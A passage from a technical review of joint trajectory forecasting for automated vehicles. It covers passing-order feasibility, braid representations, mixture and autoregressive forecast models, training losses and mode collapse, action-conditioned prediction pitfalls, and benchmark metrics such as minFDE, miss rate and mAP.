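accelerating: *t* = (√(100 + 2.94*x*) − 10) / 1.47

braking: *t* = (10 − √(100 − 2.94*x*)) / 1.47

If *x* is more than 34 m, the second formula has no solution because the car stops before the point. At the start, A can stop 6 m short of the point while B accelerates and arrives after 3.9 seconds, so "B first" is possible. The table shows what happens if both drivers hold 10 m/s for a while before A brakes and B accelerates. Arrival times count from the moment the drivers change speed.

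| Delay before acting | A's distance | B's distance | B arrives after | A arrives after | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 50 m | 3.9 s | stops short | enough |
| 0.5 s | 35 m | 45 m | 3.6 s | stops short | enough |
| 0.7 s | 33 m | 43 m | 3.4 s | 5.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.9 s | 31 m | 41 m | 3.3 s | 4.8 s | just under 1.5 s |
| 1.1 s | 29 m | 39 m | 3.2 s | 4.2 s | 1.0 s |

"B first" remains possible until A is 31.1 m away, 0.89 seconds after the start. For the last 0.3 seconds of that time, A can no longer stop before the point but can still arrive late enough for B to go first.

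After that, "A first" is the only order that can keep the required gap, and only if A speeds up or B slows down. If both drivers held their speed for just over 3 seconds, that order would become impossible too.

The deadline depends heavily on the assumed limits. If A's driver is willing to brake at 5 m/s², "B first" stays possible for about 3 seconds, until A is 10 m away. It is ruled out after 0.9 seconds only if both drivers stay within comfortable limits. A system that dropped "B first" from its forecast at 0.9 seconds would have no prediction for the case where B accelerates anyway and A has to brake hard.

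Other traffic can also change the deadline. If a car ahead of B kept it from exceeding 10 m/s, the deadline in this example would be 0.67 seconds instead of 0.89. A car close behind A could limit how hard A can safely brake. Hugenholtz and colleagues test each pair in isolation, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They argue that the results remain valid because feasibility depends mainly on whether the yielding car can brake in time, but that seems too strong given these effects.

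### How the number of joint outcomes grows

A scene with *n* independent conflicts has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> joint outcomes if each conflict can be resolved in two ways. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (Lee, 2026) counts the ways one ship can pass several others, each to port or starboard. There are four ways to pass two ships, and there would be 32 ways to pass five.

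That count includes only the ego ship's own conflicts. If every pair among the agents conflicts, the total grows much faster:

| Agents | Conflicting pairs | Combinations of pairwise orders | Possible orders if all paths meet at one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 |

The last column is smaller because some combinations are contradictory. Grégoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013) point out in *Optimal cooperative motion planning for vehicles at intersections* that if the paths of cars A, B and C all meet at one point, A cannot go before B, B before C and C before A. Removing such cycles leaves only the orders in which the cars can queue. If the paths cross at three separate points, a cycle can work, because each car can pass ahead of one car and behind the other.

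If robots can wait outside the junction, any order without a cycle is feasible, because they can go through one at a time. Some orders with a cycle end in deadlock, with every robot waiting for another. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) shows that a central controller can rule out deadlock when it assigns the priorities, before any robot enters.

Geometry also rules out some outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe a scene in which the ego vehicle cannot pass a car on the right because there is too little space. A ship may be unable to take a clear route on one side because, as Lee notes, its tightest turn can have a radius of several ship lengths.

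Assumptions about behaviour narrow the list further. In theory, two cars could circle each other any number of times, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues assume that drivers want short, collision-free paths. This leaves two outcomes for a pair whose paths cross. They also estimate how likely each remaining joint outcome is to involve a collision, and reduce that outcome's probability accordingly.

Traffic rules such as right of way should lower an outcome's probability without removing it from the list. In the experiment with yield signs, people without right of way often crossed first when the automated car imitated human drivers. Limits that exist only to save computation don't make an outcome impossible either. *CogDrive* considers only the neighbours most likely to interact, which keeps the number of combinations manageable, but conflicts with other neighbours can still occur.

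### Braids for many agents

A braid records how a group of agents pass one another, in sequence. The agents are ordered from left to right as seen from a fixed direction, and each symbol in the braid represents two neighbours in this order swapping places. *Homotopy-Aware Multi-Agent Path Planning on Plane* (Kasaura, 2026) uses σ<sub>1</sub> for a counterclockwise swap of the first and second agents, σ<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup> for a clockwise one, and σ<sub>2</sub> for a counterclockwise swap of the second and third. The name comes from plotting the agents' positions against time, which makes their paths look like strands crossing over and under each other.

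In a two-car example from Mavrogiannis and colleagues, σ<sub>1</sub> means that a red car turns left after an orange car enters the junction, and σ<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup> means that the red car turns before the orange car enters. One of their four-car crossings is written as σ<sub>3</sub>σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>σ<sub>3</sub><sup>−1</sup>σ<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>, a sequence of five swaps. Different sequences can describe the same outcome. For example, σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>3</sub> equals σ<sub>3</sub>σ<sub>1</sub>, because the two swaps involve separate pairs of cars and their order doesn't matter.

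Gregoire and colleagues prove that for cars on fixed paths that never reverse, a list of who goes first in each conflicting pair is enough to identify the homotopy class. When robots can move anywhere on a floor, the winding angles between pairs do not always identify the class. Kasaura gives two ways for three robots to reverse their left-to-right order, σ<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup> and σ<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>σ<sub>2</sub>σ<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>. In both, the robots that start first and third pass each other counterclockwise, and the other two pairs pass clockwise. All the winding angles match, but no series of small changes turns one into the other without a collision.

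Researchers can also use braids to count the outcomes that occur in real traffic. In *Analyzing Multiagent Interactions in Traffic Scenes via Topological Braids*, Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2021) divided drone recordings of four German intersections and four roundabouts into 10-second episodes. Each pair of agents may cross in either of two ways or not at all, so they put the theoretical maximum number of outcomes at 3 to the power of the number of pairs, which is 729 for four agents (six pairs).

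The paper concludes that a few simple braids dominate in most scenes, but its counts also show a long tail of rarer ones. At one intersection, 386 episodes produced 41 different braids, while at the roundabout with the most data, 1,050 episodes produced 476. Some of that variety may not matter for safety, because a braid records a swap whenever two cars change places in the chosen view, even if they are in separate lanes and never conflict. But the study also left out agents slower than 14 m/s, which probably removed many cars that were giving way.

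### What each kind of label misses

Labels based on lanes or routes describe where a vehicle ends up. *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark for driving decisions, compares the last part of a predicted path with the original route and a target route, and assigns the path to the nearer one. In most of its categories, it marks the path as ambiguous if the two distances differ by less than 0.5 m. A car therefore gets the same label whether it crosses ahead of another car or waits for it, as long as it finishes on the same route.

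Manoeuvre labels can also fail to distinguish going first from waiting. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2025) starts from manoeuvres such as following the lane, changing lane or turning. It then uses a triangular probability distribution to model how far forward or back a vehicle might be within each manoeuvre. This distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent both going first and waiting.

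Homotopy labels capture the order in which cars pass but give little information about their routes. If two cars' paths never meet, their homotopy class may not show whether one of them turned or went straight. The lane labels in Chen and colleagues' Categorical Traffic Transformer provide that information.

Differences in speed within a class also disappear. In the worked example, "A first" applies whether B arrives 1.5 or 10 seconds later, and whether the braking is gentle or an emergency stop. Mavrogiannis and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that braids filter out the time between vehicles and erratic manoeuvres. This can be useful for coordinating robots, because a robot can brake unexpectedly without the group having to agree on a new order. But it is a serious loss when judging danger, because a near miss can have the same label as a safe crossing.

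The order in which two vehicles pass also doesn't show whether either one was driven aggressively. *CogDrive* labels the direction in which the line between two vehicles rotates as yielding, neutral or aggressive, but that line rotates the same way whether the first car was already well ahead or forced its way through.

Hesitation and partial yielding are harder to label because the order may still be open. A driver may slow down enough to invite the other car to go but not enough to let it through safely, and then change their mind. The final label records only who went first. If the forecast ends while both cars are still waiting, the label can be wrong. Suppose A and B from the winding-angle example both stop 10 m before the crossing point. The line between them has turned about 6° counterclockwise, so with a threshold of zero the label is "B first", although neither car has crossed. A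 threshold of 30° would correctly leave this pair in the static class, but cars following each other down a road would get the same label. A separate label for unresolved conflicts would avoid both problems.

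## Forecasting several joint futures

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are about to meet at a crossing, and each goes or yields with probability 0.5. A marginal forecast gives these probabilities for each car separately. To find the probability of a combination, a planner has to multiply them, which gives 25% for every combination. A joint forecast gives probabilities for the combinations, so it can assign 50% to each order of passing and 0% to both cars going or both yielding.

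| Outcome | Marginals multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes, other car yields | 25% | 50% |
| Other car goes, ego vehicle yields | 25% | 50% |
| Both go | 25% | 0% |
| Both wait | 25% | 0% |

Multiplying the two cars' probabilities is correct only if their choices are independent, and drivers who watch each other do not choose independently. More accurate marginal forecasts would not help, because each car goes half the time in both columns. If *p* is the chance that both go, the chance that both wait is also *p*, and each order of passing has probability 0.5 − *p*. Any value of *p* from 0 to 0.5 fits the same two marginal forecasts.

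Mészáros (2026), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, warns that marginal forecasts can make a collision look far more likely than it is. A planner that uses the 25% estimate will brake for crashes that the other driver would have avoided. Marginal forecasts can also understate the risk. If a parked van that the sensors missed hides two other cars from each other, both may go more often than the product of their marginal probabilities implies.

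Most research nevertheless focused on marginal forecasts for years. The main reason, according to *FJMP* (Rowe, 2023), is that the popular benchmarks scored each agent separately. Several of those benchmarks have since added a joint version.

### The mixture behind a joint forecast

Most joint forecasts are a mixture of *K* modes:

*p*(*Y* | *S*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π*<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*Y* | *S*)

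*S* is everything the system has observed, and *Y* is a joint future, with a path for every agent. Each *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is a density concentrated around one joint future, and the weights *π*<sub>*k*</sub> add up to 1. Two modes, each with a weight of 0.5, are enough for the crossing. In the first, the ego vehicle is early and the other car is late, and in the second, the order is reversed.

Within a mode, models usually treat the remaining small variations as independent across time steps, and often across agents. Only the shared label *k* then specifies which paths go together. If each car had its own label, the forecast would be marginal again.

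A short list of joint futures can leave out possible outcomes. The Waymo benchmark for interacting agents allows six joint futures. A scene with three unrelated conflicts, each with two possible outcomes, has eight combined outcomes, so the list would miss at least two. Marginal forecasts with two modes per car would cover all eight, but they would also include many combinations that end in a crash.

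### How models produce different modes

The simplest way to get *K* different guesses is to start from *K* different places, as MultiPath does with its fixed trajectories, called anchors. *BEVTraj* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MultiPath with MTR, a 2022 model that starts from endpoints found by clustering recorded paths. Many recent models instead use learned queries, one per mode. A query is a list of numbers adjusted during training. The network combines each query with its description of the scene and turns the result into a path and a score.

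The network produces all the modes in one pass, which is fast, but nothing in the design stops two queries from producing the same path. Fixed anchors keep the modes apart, but a handful of anchors rarely suits every scene, so designers use many. According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, several leading models produce 64 modes and then cut them to five or six. Some models convert the modes' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Others, including the ModeSeq models described below, give each mode a confidence between 0 and 1 that is meant only for ranking. If a planner multiplies those confidences by the harm a crash would cause, the result has no clear meaning.

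Goal-based models choose a destination first and then fill in the path. DenseTNT, from 2021, scores a dense set of candidate points along the lanes, picks a few and completes a trajectory to each. Each path's probability comes from the score of its goal. The method needs good candidates, which DenseTNT takes from a detailed lane map. Kong and colleagues' BEVTraj works without a map. It builds a top-down picture of the scene from cameras and lidar and uses it to propose a small number of goals. A goal a few seconds ahead can distinguish a car that went from one that waited, since the car that waited will be further back. It does not indicate what the other car did unless the model chooses goals for both cars together.

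Latent-variable models get variety from a hidden random quantity *z*. The model draws a value of *z*, and a decoder turns that value and the scene into a future. If every agent's decoder receives the same *z*, the result is a joint future. When *z* has only a few possible values, the model can output a probability for each. When it is continuous, an engineer has to draw many futures and count how often each outcome occurs. The decoder may also learn to ignore *z*, and then every draw gives nearly the same future.

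Normalising flows are a variant with a reversible decoder, so the model can calculate the exact density of any path. Mészáros uses them for this reason, and found that they fit better on compressed trajectories. To find the probability of an outcome, such as the other car yielding, an engineer must still add up the density over all the paths with that outcome, which in practice again means sampling and counting.

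Another family builds the future one step at a time, in the way a language model writes text. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe Waymo's version. The model has a fixed vocabulary of small movements, called motion tokens. At every step it draws one token for each agent, adds the movements to the scene and continues. In symbols,

*p*(*A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*T*</sub> | *S*) = ∏<sub>*t*</sub> ∏<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*m*</sup> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *S*)

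where *a*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*m*</sup> is agent *m*'s token at step *t* and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of all agents' tokens at that step. The second product means that agents move independently within a step, given everything that happened before it. The model predicts 176 tokens for eight agents over 11 seconds, or two per agent per second. In a tie, both cars may therefore speed up in the same half-second. At the next step each car's movement depends on what the other has just done, and one can back off. Multiplied marginals assume independence for the whole forecast, while this model assumes it for half a second at a time.

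Each run gives one joint future, so the probability of an outcome is estimated by counting how often it occurs over many runs. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 futures and group them into 12 representative paths for each agent. Counting is unreliable for rare outcomes, since an outcome with a true probability of 2% will be missing from all 64 draws about 27% of the time. Grouping each agent's paths separately, as many benchmarks require, also turns the joint samples back into marginal modes, which don't show which paths occurred together. An engineer who needs the order of passing would need to group whole scenes instead, for example by the sign of the winding angle between two cars.

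Diffusion models start from random noise in place of the agents' paths and remove it in many small steps, guided by the scene. Different starting noise leads to different futures, and an engineer again has to count samples to get probabilities. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, credit these models with better coverage of the possible modes, but consider them too slow for use on a vehicle because they repeat many steps, while other models need only one pass.

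### Building a joint future from separate agents

A system that already has *K* marginal modes for each of *N* agents could list all the combinations and discard those in which agents collide. Two agents with six modes each have 36 combinations, and some models select from such a list. But eight agents have 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million. The marginal weights also don't reliably indicate which combinations are likely, as the 25% example shows, so the system needs an additional model to score them.

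*FJMP* avoids the list by forecasting agents in a sequence. For each pair that interacts, a network predicts which agent will influence the other. The "influencer" is the one that reaches the conflict point first, and the other is the "reactor". Arrows from influencers to reactors form a graph, and the method removes arrows until no cycles remain. It then forecasts the agents with no influencers, followed by each of the others given the forecasts for its influencers:

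*P*(*Y* | *X*, *C*) = ∏<sub>*n*</sub> *P*(*Y*<sub>*n*</sub> | *Y*<sub>pa(*n*)</sub>, *X*, *C*)

*X* is the agents' past motion, *C* is the map, and pa(*n*) is the set of agents with arrows pointing to agent *n*. At the crossing, the model could forecast that the ego vehicle goes with probability 0.5, and that the other car yields if the ego vehicle goes and goes if the ego vehicle yields. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct 50–50 split between the two joint outcomes. The method handled scenes with up to 50 agents, while M2I, an earlier model of this type, handled only two.

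All of the forecast's joint futures share one graph, which makes it harder to predict both possible orders of passing because the arrow is defined by that order. The formula can in principle represent both orders whichever way the arrow points. But in training, the arrow always matches the order that occurred, so the decoder is unlikely to learn to produce the reverse. An engineer could run the decoder once for each plausible graph, though the number of graphs grows quickly.

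Rowe also shows cases where the graph was right but the influencer's predicted path was wrong, which made the reactor's forecast wrong too. Mészáros found that having a network learn the interaction graph from data can make the predicted distribution worse, and that rules based on human reasoning could do better.

*JAM* and *SHARP* use marginal forecasts as raw material and decode the joint futures afterwards. In the first stage of Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *JAM*, the model produces 64 marginal proposals for each agent. Each proposal belongs to a different region of endpoints, so training obliges the model to learn unusual paths as well as common ones. The second stage takes in the proposals, including the predicted positions and speeds at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and outputs six joint futures for two interacting agents. Lin and colleagues compared this with marginal and joint models on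 the Waymo data:

| Model | Final error of closest guess | Miss rate | Mean average precision | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, no classes of path | 3.49 m | 62% | 0.090 | 11.0 ms |
| Marginal, with classes of path | 2.38 m | 54% | 0.164 | 11.0 ms |
| Joint, six queries | 2.03 m | 48% | 0.121 | 15.3 ms |
| Joint, GameFormer | 1.95 m | 46% | 0.131 | 13.7 ms |
| JAM | 1.90 m | 44% | 0.153 | 17.8 ms |

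The miss rate is the share of cases in which no guess comes close enough to what happened. Mean average precision is higher when a model gives high scores to guesses that match. Joint decoding clearly helps with position, but the marginal model with classes has the best mean average precision, higher even than JAM's. Lin and colleagues conclude that joint models tend to overlook low-probability modes, such as a sharp left turn in one of their examples.

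The comparison is uneven because the marginal model with classes had 24 queries and the first joint model had six. A further test suggests that the number of proposals matters more than the classes. When Lin and colleagues kept 64 marginal proposals but removed the classes, JAM's precision fell only from 0.153 to 0.146, compared with 0.129 without marginal proposals.

*SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) joins the forecasts at an earlier point. The model runs a marginal forecast for each agent but keeps the internal description of each mode. It adds each agent's position in the scene, shares information between these descriptions across agents and across each agent's modes, and then decodes *K* joint futures. SHARP is mainly designed to handle histories of different lengths, since a car that has just come into view has a much shorter history than one the system has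 followed for several seconds. It processes the scene in short windows and carries information forward from one to the next.

Whole-scene decoding skips the marginal stage. In the joint version of the 2026 model by Zhou and colleagues, each mode holds a description of every agent's path, and the model passes information between the agents within a mode before it outputs their paths. It pools the descriptions into a single score for each combination of paths, and has only *K* joint futures to rank.

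None of these designs guarantees a forecast without collisions. On the Waymo interaction benchmark, Zhou and colleagues' model had an overlap rate of 19%, with 13% for vehicles and 29% for pedestrians. The overlap rate measures how often predicted road users run into others. A planner should still check a joint forecast for collisions before using it.

### Training on one outcome per scene

Each recorded driving scene shows only one outcome, even when others were possible. If a car yielded, for example, the recording doesn't show that it could have gone first. A model can therefore learn the full set of outcomes only from similar scenes that ended differently. Whether it learns them depends largely on the loss, the penalty that training reduces.

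A squared-error loss on one guess leads to the average, as the obstacle example showed. The natural loss for a mixture is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded future *Y*\*:

*L* = −log Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π*<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*Y*\*)

In principle this loss rewards the right answer, but that answer is hard to reach by small adjustments. Suppose a model has two bell curves for the drivers who split evenly around that obstacle, and both curves start in the middle. Each curve is equally responsible for every recorded driver, so training pulls both left as often as right, and neither moves. A slight difference at the start can break this tie, but *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* reports that full-likelihood training often ends with nearly identical trajectories in every mode, so training this way is one route to mode collapse.

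Most current models use a winner-takes-all loss instead. Training finds the guess closest to the recorded future and improves only that guess and its weight:

*L* = −log *π*<sub>*c*</sub> − log *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*Y*\*), where *c* is the closest guess

In the obstacle example, a guess slightly to the left of the middle is the closest one to all the drivers who go left, so training moves it towards them and moves the other guess right. The same paper shows that the guesses behave like the centres in K-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into *K* groups and represents each by its average. Each guess is therefore still an average of its group, and if a group contains both drivers who went and drivers who yielded, its guess is somewhere between them.

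K-means also places its centres where they reduce the average error most, which need not be where the distinct outcomes are. Suppose a model makes two guesses, and 99% of drivers go first and finish spread evenly over an 8 m stretch of road, while 1% yield and finish 15 m behind the middle of that stretch. With one guess on each outcome, the mean squared error is 5.3 m². With both guesses on the drivers who go, it is about 3.0 m², so minimising the error leaves yielding out. Covering yielding gives a lower error only when more than about 2.5% of drivers yield. With more guesses that threshold falls, because each further split of the common outcome reduces the error by less.

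Splitting one outcome among several guesses also distorts the probabilities. Suppose 70% of drivers go, at widely varying speeds, and 30% stop at the line. A model with eight guesses might use seven for going, with a weight of 10% each, and one for stopping, with a weight of 30%. Stopping then has the highest weight of any single guess, although going is more than twice as likely.

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* measured the effect on Wayformer, a Waymo model with 64 guesses. The figures are the distance between the recorded final position and the closest of five guesses:

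| How the five guesses were obtained | nuScenes | Waymo data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring five of 64 | 8.29 m | 10.99 m |
| Highest-scoring five after correcting the weights | 5.70 m | 10.37 m |
| Merging the 64 into five groups | 3.05 m | 4.97 m |
| Training with only five guesses | 2.98 m | 3.71 m |

The correction retrains only the weights, not the paths, so that each recorded future counts partly towards every guess near it, in proportion to how well that guess explains it. Merging replaces each group with its weighted average, so it can bring back the blurring that winner-takes-all training was meant to avoid. On the Waymo data, both treatments raised the share of scenes that all five guesses missed, from about 70% to 76%. When the number of guesses is known in advance, training with that number is the best option in the table.

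Researchers disagree on whether winner-takes-all training prevents mode collapse. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* says that it does, while Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ModeSeq*, list it as a cause. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The guesses do spread out, but they may cover only different speeds of the same outcome. Guesses that rarely win also receive little training and can end up as near-copies of others. If a planner has to allow for the other car going first, six guesses that the car will yield at different speeds are as much of a failure as six identical paths.

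### Early-match training

ModeSeq produces modes one after another. Each new mode depends on those before it, so the model has information about which futures it has already covered. It can also produce more modes at test time than in training, which is useful when a scene is unusually uncertain.

The training rule relies on this order. Let *d*(*k*) be the distance between guess *k* and the recorded future, and let *δ* be a tolerance. The rule selects

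*k*† = the smallest *k* with *d*(*k*) ≤ *δ*

If no guess is within the tolerance, it selects the closest one, as winner-takes-all does. Training moves guess *k*† towards the recorded future and sets its target score to 1. Every other guess gets a target score of 0, even if it was closer to the recorded future.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 m and the first three guesses are 1.5 m, 0.4 m and 9 m from what happened. Winner-takes-all training would improve the second guess. The early-match rule improves the first and lowers the score of the second. The second can then score high only in scenes where it covers an outcome the first missed.

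In the 2026 extension, Zhou and colleagues apply the rule to whole scenes. They combine the agents' distances into one, select the earliest joint future within the tolerance, and improve all the agents' paths in it together. A further term penalises the model unless the selected future scores at least 0.1 higher than the futures that do not match. The model produces its modes in parallel, using a mask that lets each mode draw only on earlier ones. This takes about 48 ms per scene, compared with 143 ms for six modes in the one-by-one version.

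The tolerance only limits distance, so if two cars pass slowly and close together, a joint future in which the wrong car goes first might still count as a match.

The early-match rule alone helps only modestly. On the Waymo validation data for single agents, using it instead of ordinary winner-takes-all training raised mean average precision from 0.409 to 0.420 and lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but the final error of the closest guess rose from 1.15 to 1.19 m. A small change to winner-takes-all training, no longer penalising the scores of other guesses that also match, was enough to raise mean average precision to 0.416, though it did not lower the miss rate.

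The sequence has a larger effect when a planner can use only a few modes. A version trained to predict three modes had slightly better precision (0.448) than another model, QCNet, had with six (0.445). But it missed the recorded future in 20% of cases, compared with 13% for QCNet. Good precision with few modes means that the common outcomes come first, but less common ones may still be missing.

### Recent results and the effect of scale

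For two interacting agents, the 2026 ModeSeq extension has the strongest results in its paper's snapshot of the Waymo interaction leaderboard, and it won the 2025 challenge. The entries forecast six joint futures:

| Model | Final error of closest joint guess | Miss rate | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's LSTM baseline | 5.03 m | 78% | 0.065 |
| IMPACT | 2.27 m | 43% | 0.266 |
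| RetroMotion | 2.09 m | 43% | 0.252 |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 1.69 m | 38% | 0.295 |

Even the winner missed in 38% of cases, and in 49% of those involving cyclists. On the single-agent version of the task, where each agent has its own list of guesses, a combination of several ModeSeq models missed in 12% of cases. The two tasks use different scenes, so the gap only roughly shows how much harder it is to get two agents right in the same guess.

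SHARP leads a comparison on another dataset, Argoverse 2, where models forecast all the scored agents in a scene. The closest of its six joint futures had an average final error of 1.15 m, compared with 1.24 m for the previous best model in the table and 1.89 m for FJMP. Prutsch and colleagues attribute this result to combining accurate marginal forecasts with a light joint stage. SHARP runs in 30 ms per scene. These figures are not comparable with the Waymo ones because the scenes, agents and forecast lengths differ.

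Two different designs do well, one that decodes whole scenes and one that starts from separate agents, so architecture alone does not seem to determine performance. More data and computing power offer another way to improve. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 step-by-step models, with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As training compute increased, the loss fell smoothly, roughly following a power law. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.44. Ten times as much compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

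At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need more data because driving data contains few examples of unusual behaviour. That fits the K-means example, in which covering an outcome is worthwhile only if it occurs often enough. A small model is also convenient because it must run on a car. Larger models also failed in fewer scenarios when they drove a simulated car, though failures included making much more or less progress than the human driver did.

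The loss also appeared to level off towards a floor. Some of that floor may reflect true uncertainty in traffic, which no model of this kind could remove with the same inputs. Baniodeh and colleagues do not settle whether it does, since repeated data, overlapping examples and information lost in the perception stage could produce a similar curve. If some of the floor does reflect true uncertainty, a perfect model would still forecast several outcomes when two road users reach a crossing at almost the same time.

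Their distance measures score each agent separately, so they do not show whether scale improves predictions of which agent passes first. A model could score better on them by predicting speeds and lanes correctly while still pairing one agent's path with the wrong path for another.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's action

A planner needs to predict what the other car will do if the ego vehicle takes a particular action. A forecast that does not take the ego action as an input implicitly averages over everything the ego vehicle might do. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a model that takes a planned ego path as an additional input and returns a distribution over another agent's paths. The model was trained on recorded driving, with the path the recorded car actually took as the input.

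A planner can use a joint forecast to answer a similar question without retraining. It keeps the joint futures in which the ego vehicle does what it plans to do, discards the rest and rescales the remaining weights. In the forecast from the start of this section, the other car yields in every future in which the ego vehicle goes, so the planner would conclude that going is perfectly safe.

That conclusion confuses an action someone observed with an action the ego vehicle chooses. The forecast says that in recorded encounters where one driver went, the other yielded. But those drivers went partly because they could see that the other was going to yield. Suppose half of all drivers are patient and half are in a hurry, and that people on the spot can usually tell which, from a glance or a slight change of speed that the recording doesn't capture:

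| Other driver | Share of encounters | How often a human in the ego position goes | How often the other driver yields if the ego vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| In a hurry | 50% | 10% | 20% |

In the recordings, a human in the ego position goes in half of the encounters, and the other driver yields in (0.45 + 0.01) / 0.50 = 92% of those. A model trained on the recordings will learn that figure, which describes them correctly. But suppose an automated car goes whenever its planner selects that action and cannot detect whether the other driver is in a hurry. It will meet hurried and unhurried drivers equally often, so the other driver will yield in only 60% of encounters.

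*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a model that takes an action as input predicts what tends to follow that action. This prediction alone does not identify how the world would respond to an action that nobody chose, and claims about that response need explicit causal assumptions. In the example, the necessary assumption is that the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the human's choice and the other driver's response. If the inputs included who was in a hurry, the model would predict 100% for one group and 20% for the other, and the error would disappear.

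A second error arises when the model receives the ego vehicle's whole future path at once. If a driver crosses without slowing during the next five seconds, the other car has usually yielded in the first two. A model given the whole path can therefore use the end of it to infer what the other car did earlier. Filtering a list of complete joint futures by that path has the same effect.

Step-by-step models can avoid this second error because the planner fixes the ego vehicle's movement at each step, and the other agents' next movements depend only on what has happened so far. *PV-WM* (2026), a model of vehicles and pedestrians' body movements, credits MotionLM with supporting this kind of rollout. MotionLM is the 2023 design that Baniodeh and colleagues built on. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does something similar with a learned driving policy for every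 car. In its example, changing one vehicle's motion lets a second car advance further, which lets a third set off earlier. But simulating the scene step by step does not show who is in a hurry, so it does not correct the 92% error.

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by taking the action as input but not using it. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes a test for this, applied to a model that forecasts which parts of a future camera image will be road, car or pedestrian. At test time, the experimenters replace the real ego action with one from another scene, or with the average action from the training data. In one example, the car was turning left and both replacements amounted to driving straight on. If the forecast hardly changes when the action does, the model is not using the action. The test measures only whether the forecast depends on the action, so a forecast that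 does change may still change in the wrong way.

To measure how another driver responds to the ego vehicle, an engineer has to decide the ego vehicle's action before seeing what the other driver does. Broaddus and colleagues did this in their yield-sign experiment by programming the automated car in advance. Their results therefore estimate, at least in a simulator, what happens when a car goes regardless of the other driver's behavior. Recordings of drivers who chose when to go cannot provide that estimate.

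## Checking whether a forecast covers the outcomes that matter

A forecast can be close to the recorded positions on average and still leave out the outcome that a planner most needs to prepare for. The usual scores measure this closeness, so evaluators need other measures to check whether a forecast includes both the case where one agent passes first and the case where the other does, with sensible probabilities.

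### Distance errors and misses

The displacement error is the distance between a predicted position and the recorded one at the same moment. Average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the last step. A predicted path that is off by 1, 2 and 6 m after one, two and three seconds has an ADE of 3 m and an FDE of 6 m.

For a forecast with *K* guesses, benchmarks usually report the error of the closest guess, written minADE<sub>*K*</sub> or minFDE<sub>*K*</sub>. This avoids penalising a model for including outcomes that were possible but did not happen. But an extra guess can never make the score worse, so a comparison is fair only between models with the same number of guesses. The score also ignores probabilities, so the closest guess counts the same whether the model gave it 1% or 90%. The Argoverse 2 benchmark therefore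 has a variant called Brier-minFDE. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) explains that this variant adds (1 − *π*)² to the distance, where *π* is the closest guess's probability. Lowering *π* from 90% to 10% raises the score as much as another 0.8 m of error.

The miss rate depends on how close a guess has to be to count as a match. In Argoverse 2, the guess must end within 2 m of the recorded end point. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the agent's heading, whose size depends on the agent's speed. Waymo ranks entries in its interactive challenge by mean average precision (mAP), which uses the same rectangle but also takes confidence into account. Waymo sorts all the guesses in the dataset by confidence and counts a guess as correct only if it is the most confident one inside the rectangle. It then averages the results over types of path, such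 as straight, left turn and stationary. Because these types describe routes, the average gives no particular weight to which agent went first.

A model can do well on one of these scores at the expense of another. Bunching the guesses around the most common outcome lowers the distance error, while miss rate and mAP improve when the guesses spread out. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, demonstrated this with a single trained model. They drew samples from its predicted distribution and picked six end points in two different ways:

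| How they chose the six end points | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lie close to the samples | 1.03 m | 12.0% | 0.114 |
| To cover as many rectangles as possible | 1.33 m | 9.0% | 0.499 |

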